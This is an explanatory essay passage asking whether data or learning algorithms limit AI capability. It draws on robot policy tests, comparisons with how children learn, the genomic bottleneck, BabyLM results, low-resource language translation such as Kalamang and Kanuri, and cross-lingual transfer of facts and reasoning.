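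This reply is right that the reason the recordings are missing doesn't matter to the knowledge hypothesis, which is about what a system has learned. But it does not justify the original inference, because the overall lag could look the same if the direct effect of weak hands were 45 points and the effect of data were 15. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to change the amount of data while keeping the hands the same.

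*TouchBridge* suggests that robot training data is becoming easier to collect. Policies trained on 60 recordings of people succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on 60 teleoperated demonstrations. Cheap recordings of people can therefore add a lot of data without any change to the robot.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test would start with one robot and about ten tasks that a teleoperator can complete at least 95% of the time while seeing only through the policy's cameras. That would rule out tasks that the hardware or the cameras make impossible. The experimenters would then train policies with two learning methods, each on a small and a large set of demonstrations. All four policies would start from the same pretrained model and have the same computing budget and harness.

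Let S(data, method) be the success rate. The effect of data with the old method is

S(large, old) − S(small, old)

and the effect of the new method with little data is

S(small, new) − S(small, old)

If robots lag mainly because they lack data, using the larger dataset should help much more than switching to the new method, and the new method should also need the large dataset to do well. If they lag mainly because of their algorithms, a good enough new method should do about as well with the small dataset as the old method does with the large one. If the new method does worse than that, a better one might still exist, so researchers would need to repeat the test as methods improve.

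The trials should follow Arkhangelskiy's procedure, in which a computer chooses the next policy at random and the robot's operator does not know which one it is. Testing all four policies in the same session would keep a moved camera or a worn gripper from giving one of them an advantage. The experimenters should score each step as well as the whole task, and run a simulated copy with and without pauses to measure how much slow responses hurt performance.

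Larger effects take fewer trials to detect, because the number required falls roughly with the square of the difference. Detecting a 20-point difference takes roughly 40 to 90 paired trials, about a sixteenth as many as detecting a five-point difference. Running 100 trials for each of four policies on each of ten tasks would require 4,000 trials, or about 133 hours at two minutes each. Repeating the experiment with a better hand but the same number of demonstrations would measure the direct effect of hardware, without the extra data that better hands usually bring.

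## Why do people learn physical skills from so little experience?

Researchers can only compare existing learning methods, so their tests do not show how good a learner could become. Children give some idea, because they learn to handle objects and to talk from much less experience than AI systems use. This is the main argument for the algorithm hypothesis.

### A child's 22,000 hours

Suppose a child is awake for 12 hours a day on average. By her fifth birthday, she has been awake for

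5 × 365 × 12 = 21,900 hours

That is less than a quarter of the 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings used to train *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. Yet an ordinary five-year-old can pour a drink, pull on her socks and open an unfamiliar cupboard, while the best robot policy on RoboDojo fails more than half the time.

The 12-hour average is an assumption. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) assumes about 10 hours a day, which would give 18,250 hours. The child also spends much of that time being carried, eating or watching other people. If she handles objects for a third of the 12 hours, she has had only about 7,300 hours of practice.

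However, all the child's hours come from her own body, while Xiaomi's 100,000 hours show people holding grippers. Xiaomi's own robots supplied only about 7,200 hours. Counting only practice with the learner's own body, the child has had as much as the robots or more. The gap in experience is therefore much less certain than the gap in skill.

### Learning to talk from 50 million words

The gap is much wider for language. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay by a parent of two young children, calculates a deliberately high limit on what a child hears by age four:

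100 words a minute × 60 × 12 hours × 365 × 4 ≈ 105 million words

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a more realistic figure of about 50 million words by age five. By then, children process sentence structure much as adults do. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen about 15 trillion words, or 300,000 times as many. But it has also learned many subjects and languages that a child has not, so only part of that ratio reflects slower learning.

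In the BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, researchers train language models on child-sized amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit for the latest edition at 100 million words, with a smaller track for 10 million. The standard grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

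The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Models can therefore learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from very little text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

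Models do much worse on rarer constructions that children master. An English speaker turns "the boy who is tall can swim" into a question by moving "can", which belongs to the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Bazin and colleagues found that small models barely beat chance at forming questions, and that training on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help.

The latest results show a similar split between grammar and knowledge. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score in the new multilingual track was 80.75% in September 2026. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best main-track score on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge about the world, was 59.54%, less than ten points above chance. This supports the knowledge hypothesis for text, since a model can learn most of the grammar from a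 small amount of training data but not much about the world.

Better learning methods have helped, but not enough to close the gap. Charpentier and colleagues report that changing the training objective or the network worked best, and that ordering the text from easy to hard, the most popular approach, was less effective. Even so, no new entry in the 2025 main track beat a baseline built on the previous year's winner. Models could also train on the text up to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

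The ability to learn quickly may depend partly on data. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing language models by putting instructions and examples in a prompt, but found that the models had seen too little text to learn reliably that way. They cite earlier research in which the internal circuits needed for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A young child can copy a new game after one demonstration, so either she acquires the same ability from much less experience or she is born with part of it.

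### Moravec's paradox

People may seem to learn physical skills quickly because evolution has already provided much of what they need. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in the 1980s to explain why computers were good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy. In a 1988 passage that *Moravec's paradox* quotes, he wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to get them to see and move as well as a one-year-old.

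Moravec's explanation was that the brain's sensory and motor areas contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seemed hard only because people are new to it. His earlier essay, *Robots That Rove*, compared the billion-year history of large life forms with the twenty years that engineers had then spent on robots.

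He had a separate explanation based on computing power. In *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, he describes how neurons check for an edge at each of the retina's million effective pixels about ten times a second. That is about ten million checks a second before the brain has recognized anything. If computing power were the whole explanation, faster computers would have solved the problem without any inherited knowledge.

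One way to test the evolutionary explanation is to look at skills too recent for evolution to have shaped. In a podcast interview summarized in *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder points out that people learn mathematics and programming quickly, although their ancestors did neither, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

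Driving is weak evidence that people learn from little experience, because a 16-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day already has about 82,000 hours of experience with moving objects, distances and other people's intentions. Ten hours of driving lessons are closer to fine-tuning than to learning from scratch. Generalist's GEN-1 also needed only about an hour of robot data per task after pretraining. Mathematics is a better example, although a student who learns it from a textbook relies on knowledge that other people took centuries to work out.

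### The genomic bottleneck

If evolution did the pretraining, its results have to fit in the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated how much room there is. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.75 gigabytes

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need

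10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing them by the same method would take about 7 kilobytes, which would fit in its genome.

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He concludes that in large brains the genome must encode rules for growing and connecting neurons instead of a wiring diagram. A short rule can produce a lot of wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

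Animals still inherit substantial useful ability despite this limit. Zador notes that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders hunt without practice. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and that what looks like fast learning often builds on structures already present at birth. Young rats, for instance, have brain cells ready to map their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, but they still have to learn each place.

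Human hand skills are a less clear case. Zador calls people an outlier because they spend so long learning, and no baby is born able to use a spoon. People may have evolved a grasping reflex, a sense of depth and an urge to pick things up, but they cannot have evolved any knowledge of zips or bottle caps.

Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. An animal adjusts its neural connections during its lifetime, while natural selection adjusts the rules that determine what it starts with and how it learns over generations, so the comparison with pretraining is imperfect. A pretrained robot policy passes on all its weights (6 gigabytes for a model with 3 billion weights), while a parent passes on a genome of less than one gigabyte that also has to describe the rest of the body. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* argues that this compression is useful because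 it favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse when its surroundings change.

This makes it hard to say which hypothesis evolution supports. A genome can encode mostly a network's design and learning rule, which count as part of the algorithm. But these evolved through selection among an enormous number of animals in the real world, so they also contain knowledge about it. The bottleneck does mean that a child can't inherit anything like the detailed store of facts in a large language model.

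### A small built-in structure, tested on children's video

Aw and colleagues tried to build a vision model that needs little innate structure. They trained it on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The model received one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches in another frame from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. The complete frame shows what everything looks like, so the model can use the few patches from the later one to work out what has moved.

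After training, the model could answer questions without labelled examples. To find the edges of a cup, a short program shifts one patch of the cup in the picture and has the model predict the rest of the scene. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the cup. The model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. A version trained on only 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

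The learning method made a large difference. When Aw and colleagues hid equal parts of both frames, the model did much worse on the same videos. V-JEPA2, a leading video model from Meta, also did worse when trained on the children's videos. This is good evidence for the algorithm hypothesis, because the data stayed the same. But the researchers wrote the programs that query the model, and those programs supplied part of its ability. The researchers suggest that evolution could have provided similar programs, which are small enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck.

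The model's understanding of physics is harder to judge. It scored close to 100% on most parts of Aw and colleagues' test, in which a hand moves one or two objects, but so did the standard version of V-JEPA2, which was trained on much more video. Models of this kind do badly on a harder test. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) compared models on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. A version of V-JEPA2 trained on 1.73 million hours of video chose correctly 52% of the time, and a related model trained on 472 hours of children's video did so 50% of the time. People scored 96%. Unlike Aw and colleagues' test, this one covers object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists.

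### How much does a child see?

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for 12 years, argues that children receive far more data than a count of words suggests. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces his calculation for a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, with a million nerve fibres from each eye carrying 10 bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

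That is about 50 times the text used to train the largest language models at the time. By July 2026, LeCun had lowered the figure to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly equal to all the text on the internet, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The new figure implies about one byte a second per fibre instead of ten.

LeCun's count is a fair objection to comparing children with models that learn only from text, but it explains much less about why robots lag, because robot models already train on video. At his lower rate, 100,000 hours of video would hold about six times as much visual data as the four-year-old has seen. The 1.73 million hours in Su and colleagues' comparison are about 80 times as long as a five-year-old has been awake, and the model still did little better than guessing. Children born blind learn to talk and to use their hands without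 any visual data.

### Touch, choice and feedback

A child can feel an egg begin to slip, the kind of information Brooks says video leaves out. She also chooses what to try. Suppose she wants to know how far a cup can tilt before it spills, and the answer is somewhere between 0 and 64 degrees. If she always tries the middle of the remaining range, six attempts narrow it to one degree. Someone watching others tilt cups at random angles would need to see about 125 attempts, on average, to learn as much. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by comparing their own movements with what they see, which a model trained on recorded video cannot do.

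Choosing what to try is part of how a learner learns, so this advantage supports the algorithm hypothesis. Astra has some of this advantage too, since it improved at robot tasks by revising its approach after each attempt. But feedback does not automatically make learning efficient. In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, researchers could have a larger model correct or score their small model's writing. Charpentier and colleagues found this less effective than ordinary training on text.

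### What the human example proves

Children learn to handle everyday objects from about 22,000 waking hours of experience, starting with less than a gigabyte of genetic information. This shows that a physical system can be more sample-efficient than current robot models.

Children's ability to learn physical skills from little experience does not prove that engineers can find a similarly efficient learner without a great deal of data. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of a child's advantage comes from that inheritance. Aw and colleagues designed a useful starting structure for vision by hand, which suggests that engineers can sometimes avoid a long search, but their model only processes visual input and has not been tested on handling objects.

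To measure how much of physical skill is inherited, researchers would need to give a machine the same experience as a child and see how far behind the child it remained. The recordings needed for this do not exist yet. The children's cameras captured what was in front of them and, in some cases, how their heads moved, but not what they felt with their fingers or how they were trying to move their muscles.

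## Why do language models do worse in languages with little text?

Languages are a cleaner test than robots of whether knowledge limits AI capability. It is fairly easy to count how much text a language has online, but nobody has recorded everything a child feels and does. When one model answers the same physics question in English and in Zulu on the same hardware, the main difference is how much text it learned from in each language.

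*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) sorts 101 languages by their number of tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English and German each have more than 100 billion, Amharic and Breton have between 10 million and a billion, and Abkhazian, a low-resource language (one with little digital text for training), has fewer than 10 million. English therefore has at least 10,000 times as much text as Abkhazian. Comparing languages is an imperfect way to measure the effect of the amount of text, because languages also differ in script, grammar and how many close relatives they have.

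### How large is the gap in 2026?

Strong models now lose little performance when they only have to understand a low-resource language. *DeepSEA* (2026) tests Southeast Asian languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate text through a series of languages and scores the result.

| Test | Model | English or high-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
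|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSEA*, mathematics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| *DeepSEA*, science | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| *DeepSEA*, questions about a passage | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Round-trip translation | Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 75.4 |

Translation is harder because the model has to write the language as well as read it. On the African and South American languages in the round-trip test, the second-best model scored only 43.7.

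The gap also depends heavily on the model. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions, proprietary models averaged 79% to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or medically specialized model averaged more than 60%. In *Left Behind* (2026), models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model designed for many languages did worst, because it answered in a related language instead of the correct one. All developers can use much the same web pages in Zulu or Mongolian, so differences this large suggest that the amount of available text only partly explains the gap.

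### Is the gap closing without more text?

A shrinking gap can be misleading, because a model that fails in every language has almost no gap. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, got round this by asking 20 models each question ten times per language and fitting

T = m × S

where S is how often a model answers a question correctly in English, T is how often it does so in another language, and m measures cross-lingual transfer (the use in one language of skills or facts learned in another). If a model is right 80% of the time in English, an m of 0.75 predicts 60% in the other language, and an m of 0.93 predicts 74%.

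On MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has 588 academic questions in each of 29 languages, the median m rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for newer ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. But the newer group on MMLU-ProX-Lite excludes five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, that still fit the older pattern. A test of factual recall showed no clear progress.

Most developers don't say how much text they use in each language, so some of this progress may come from extra text in Swahili or Yoruba. Bajpai and colleagues held the training text constant by running the same Gemini models with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking improved transfer on every benchmark. The models also tended to think longer in other languages than in English, usually by 15% to 20%. These results support the algorithm hypothesis,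 though the extra reasoning helps only if the model already knows enough of the language to understand the question.

### Problems with the tests

Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, and some of the translations are wrong. A mistranslated question makes a model look worse in that language than it is. Bajpai and colleagues used a corrected version of their mathematics test because errors in the original made it hard to estimate the gap between languages.

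Other flaws make the gap look smaller. For *Global MMLU* (2024), 200 annotators marked which questions in a popular English benchmark required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), 27.8% of the questions in that collection do. A model can use knowledge from English text to answer a question about American law that has been translated into Estonian, so the question does not test what the model knows about Estonia. In SwedishFacts, a benchmark written in Swedish, 97.8% of the questions depend on local knowledge. Newer models may also have seen the benchmark questions during training, a possibility Bajpai and colleagues could not rule out.

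Even original tests can be hard to compare across languages. On the grammar test in *M-GATE* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65 in Brazilian Portuguese and 0.49 in English. This doesn't show that it is better at Portuguese, because the scores are comparable only between models in the same language.

The languages with the least text often have no benchmark. *Nsanku* (2026) evaluates translation in 43 Ghanaian languages, and two major earlier benchmarks covered at most one of them, Twi. Averages over "low-resource languages" therefore mostly cover languages with enough speakers, money or text for someone to build a benchmark.

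### What ATLAS measured

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights. When models trained on only one language, error fell at nearly the same rate for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili as data and model size grew, so Swahili is not inherently much harder for a model to learn. Progress slowed in Hindi and Swahili when the text ran out and the models had to train on the same text again.

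To describe this slowdown, Longpre and colleagues estimate how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model trains on D tokens, where D is larger than U, the equivalent amount is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. However long training continues, the result stays below U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for example, endless repetition would never be worth more than three times the original text.

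Text in other languages can help too. To measure how much, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. If d is the number of tokens the first model trained on (42 billion) and σ is the number the second needs to reach the same error, the transfer score is

(2d − σ) / d

A score of zero means the second language made no difference, since the model needed as much text in the first. If it reached the same error after 63 billion tokens instead of 84 billion, the score would be 0.5. Longpre and colleagues measured the scores of 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 1,444 in their table.

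Close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so most pairs hindered each other. Help was often one-sided. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language.

The interference arises partly because languages share a model's limited capacity. These models had only 2 billion weights, and interference was weaker in larger ones. Longpre and colleagues calculate that covering four times as many languages without losing quality takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs about 32% less text, so with enough capacity, training on many languages together helps each one more than it hurts.

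For a language with little text, a multilingual model is a much better starting point than an untrained one. Models trained from scratch on one language caught up with those that started from a multilingual model only after 144 to 283 billion tokens. If a language had only 10 million tokens of text, a model would have to train on all of it more than 14,000 times to reach even the lower figure.

### Words in too many pieces

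Before a model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually favours sequences that are common in the training text, so an everyday English word may be one token while a Mongolian word breaks into several. At 1.3 tokens per word, a model that can read a million tokens at once can take in about 770,000 words. At four tokens per word, it can take in only 250,000, and each word takes about three times as much computation to process.

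There is less evidence about how much tokenization affects quality. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on one language needed more computation when their vocabulary had to cover many languages. TechRadar's *'A transformative moment'* describes a study by the language-services company RWS in which Google's Gemini Pro scored more than 4.5 out of 5 in Kinyarwanda. The article also reports that more efficient tokenizers lower costs and improve quality. A bad tokenizer is a design fault, so engineers can fix this part of the gap without finding more text.

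### Learning Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a Papuan language from Indonesia's Karas Islands, has fewer than 200 speakers and is essentially absent from training text, according to Ruder's *True Zero-shot MT*. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to translate it from materials in the prompt. These were a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025).

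*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives these results for translating English into Kalamang. The scores are in chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one.

| Translator | chrF |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without the materials | 17.4 |
| 2023 model with as much material as it could read at once | 45.8 |
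| Human linguist with the materials | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with the grammar and sentence pairs | 58.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 59.1 |

The models learned from a few hundred pages to translate about as well as a linguist, which looks like strong support for the algorithm hypothesis. But *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the linguist was not fluent in Kalamang and may have learned from the test sentences while translating them.

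Aycock and colleagues also tested which part of the book the models were learning from. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the results with chrF++, a stricter version of chrF that also considers word order.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
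| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The example sentences make up less than a fifth of the book but produced most or all of the gain. Translation into Kalamang was slightly better with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the book's larger vocabulary, because scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. A small translation model fine-tuned on the example sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

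So the models were mostly looking up words and copying patterns, and the book taught them much less grammar than the first results suggested. But models can learn some grammar from explanations. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) created artificial languages by disguising Latin and French. They found that a model could learn from written rules, but less well as the rules became more complicated.

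### A harder test in Kanuri

Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers but very little digital text. They gave GPT-4.1 a dictionary and a 373-page grammar that nobody had digitized before, and tested it on longer, more natural sentences. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 chrF with the whole grammar and 19.2 with only its example sentences. A linguist who had the same books and little or no knowledge of Kanuri scored 19.3.

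This result supports the knowledge hypothesis more strongly than the Kalamang scores support its rival. If a trained person can do no better with the same books, the books probably lack much of the information that a good translation needs. But the comparison used only one linguist and 102 sentences, and chrF scores correct translations too low when their wording differs from the reference. Native speakers also judged the translations and rarely found the model's or the linguist's sentences as natural as a native speaker's.

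### What newer models can do

Newer models can still barely translate Kalamang without help. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 chrF++ translating it into English, and GPT-4.1 scored 11.3. Adding relevant sections of the grammar book raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 11.3 to 27.8. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the test sentences are different. There seems to be no published score for the leading models of late 2026 when given the whole book.

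Models can, however, learn to make better use of dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to translate using these materials, and rewarded it according to its chrF score. The model's score for translating English into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6, although the training included no Kalamang. Training the model to imitate correct translations worked better for the languages in the training set, but across five unfamiliar languages it halved the average score, from 18 to 9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 27.

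The gain on Kalamang came from a better way of using the same information, as the algorithm hypothesis predicts. But the model still depended on the dictionary entries and example sentences. Versions trained and tested without the entries scored 26.3, and versions without the sentences scored 27.3. Leaving out the grammar passages made little difference (33.2).

### Translated and synthetic text

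Developers can also try to generate the missing text. Ravikumar and colleagues had a model extract words, rules and sentences from grammar books, then create new sentences by replacing a word and adjusting the grammar. They could produce up to 8,000 synthetic sentences from 400 real ones. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the results in 32 ways for each of three languages.

| Translation into English (chrF++) | Real sentences only | Synthetic data, average | Synthetic data, best version |
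|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 12.7 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Tuatschin (a Romansh dialect) | 26.4 | 25.4 | 31.7 |
| Mandan (a Native American language) | 13.1 | 10.4 | 16.4 |

The best versions look good partly because they are the highest of 32 scores. On average, the synthetic text helped only in Kalamang, and even the best Kalamang version did worse than putting sections of the grammar in the prompt. The synthetic sentences rearrange what the book and the model already contain, so the general limit on synthetic data also applies here.

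Some errors occurred because the software chose replacement words by the part of speech of their English definitions, which it sometimes got wrong. For example, "fish" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the Kalamang word it defines may only be a noun.

Training a weak model on its own translations can also make it worse. Aycock and colleagues had their small translation model translate 400 extra sentences and then trained it on the results, a method called back-translation. Its score for translating into English rose from 28.6 to 31.6, but its score for translating into Kalamang fell from 34.2 to 32.0. Training on correct human translations of the same 400 sentences raised the scores to 36.9 into English and 38.7 into Kalamang.

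Even perfectly translated text lacks local knowledge. A billion words of English news translated into Estonian would teach a model a lot of Estonian vocabulary but very little about Estonian schools, local politics or anything else that English-language newspapers rarely cover.

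## Do reasoning skills cross between languages more easily than facts?

A model that has read almost nothing about Estonian schools may still solve an Estonian arithmetic problem with a method it learned from English text. If reasoning generally crosses between languages and facts don't, a model needs to learn each skill only once, but people have to supply facts in each language. There is a similar split in robotics, where the model behind ZAP usually planned the right task before it could carry out the movements.

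A model can get a fact wrong for two reasons. It may never have read the fact in any language, which is a lack of knowledge. Or it may have learned the fact from Indonesian text but be unable to recall it when asked in German. In that case the fault is in how the model learns or recalls, and supplying the same fact again in German would be an inefficient workaround.

### How failed recall can look like failed reasoning

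Goldman and Shaham (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, a post on Google's research blog, give the example of the Sarwadharma inscription, an artifact from eastern Java that dates from 1269. Suppose someone asks a model how many years before 1300 it was written. The model has to recall the date and then subtract. If it understands the question and never guesses luckily, its chance of answering correctly is

P = r × s

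where r is the chance of recalling the date and s is the chance of subtracting correctly. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Invented case | r | s | Correct answers | Correct answers if given the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in Indonesian | 0.90 | 0.98 | 88% | 98% |
| Question in German, poor recall | 0.40 | 0.98 | 39% | 98% |
| Question in German, poor subtraction | 0.90 | 0.43 | 39% | 43% |

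A test that counts only final answers would give the same score in both German cases, and a reader might conclude that the model reasons badly in German. Supplying the date shows which step failed, but it doesn't completely isolate reasoning, because the model still has to understand the question. A model that understood only 70% of German questions would get about 69% right with the date supplied, even if it subtracted almost perfectly.

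### Hu and colleagues' experiment

To separate recall from reasoning, Hu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion weights on English questions, then tested them in nine other languages (*Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, 2024).

One set had yes-or-no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The model received either the question alone or the question with some or all of the relevant facts, such as how many children each man had. A second set had multiple-choice puzzles in arithmetic, logic and rearranging words, which needed no recall. The logic puzzles used invented names. For example, the model had to conclude that Alex is Omicron Delta from the premises that Alex is Aurora Vale and that everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta.

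Hu and colleagues measured transfer as

(|Cₛ ∩ Cₜ| / |Cₛ| − A) / (1 − A)

The ratio measures how many of the questions a model answers correctly in the language it was fine-tuned in it also answers correctly in another language, corrected for random guessing. If a model fine-tuned in English gets 800 four-option puzzles right in English and 740 of those right in French, the uncorrected share is 92.5%. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the ratio is (0.925 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 90%.

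On the puzzles, transfer often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages. On the yes-or-no questions, every model transferred better in every language when given the facts, and the model studied most closely transferred less well as it was given fewer of them.

Arabic and Hebrew were the main exceptions on the puzzles for two of the models. Versions with further training in Hebrew reached over 95%, so the original models probably understood too little Hebrew to use a skill they already had. It made no significant difference whether the models learned the puzzles in a language with a lot of text, such as German, or one with little, such as Arabic.

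However, the puzzles were simple, and the models had done badly on them before fine-tuning, so the transfer may have been partly familiarity with the format. The experiment is good evidence that models can share a simple procedure between languages, but weaker evidence that they can share long or unfamiliar reasoning.

### Facts that only one Wikipedia contains

Testing whether facts cross between languages requires facts that a model has probably seen in only one language. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They turned these into 384 questions, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. Human annotators checked the questions and translations.

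The benchmark has two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language being tested. The transfer score is the same share, but calculated only over the questions that the model answered correctly in the source language.

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success in the original test, at 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. Goldman and Shaham's post from April 2025 adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, with overall success of 52.6% and a transfer score of 77.0%. The share of facts each model recalled in the source language, which is overall success divided by transfer, rose only from about 64% to 68%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using facts in more languages, not from learning more facts.

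Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help.

| Help given to the model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Title of the source article, in its original language | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| Source text | 94.3% | 96.0% |

The model could almost always answer in another language when given the text, but it had trouble recalling facts without it. Even a hint that contained no part of the answer helped, so the model had stored some facts that it could not recall from the question alone.

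Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, found much the same with newer models and facts that postdated their training. They gave the models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, and only the non-English article contained the needed fact. Five large models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or the other language. Three models with 8 billion weights did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. When the two articles contradicted each other, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question.

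The transfer score can exaggerate how much a model loses between languages. A model that answers each question correctly half the time, at random, in both languages would have a transfer score of only 50%, although it does equally well in both. Bajpai and colleagues avoided this with their measure m, which compares how often a model is right when it answers the same question repeatedly. Two open OpenAI models, with 20 and 120 billion weights, both had an m of about 0.82 on ECLeKTic, although their transfer scores were 53.5% and 61%, respectively.

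By contrast, Bajpai and colleagues describe transfer on their academic questions and school mathematics problems as nearly solved. The comparison is rough because the 0.82 comes from only two models, but it suggests that facts do cross between languages, though less well than reasoning does.

### The crosslingual knowledge barrier

In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) mixed languages within questions from a popular English multiple-choice set. They put the question and each option into a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%, although it translates well between all five.

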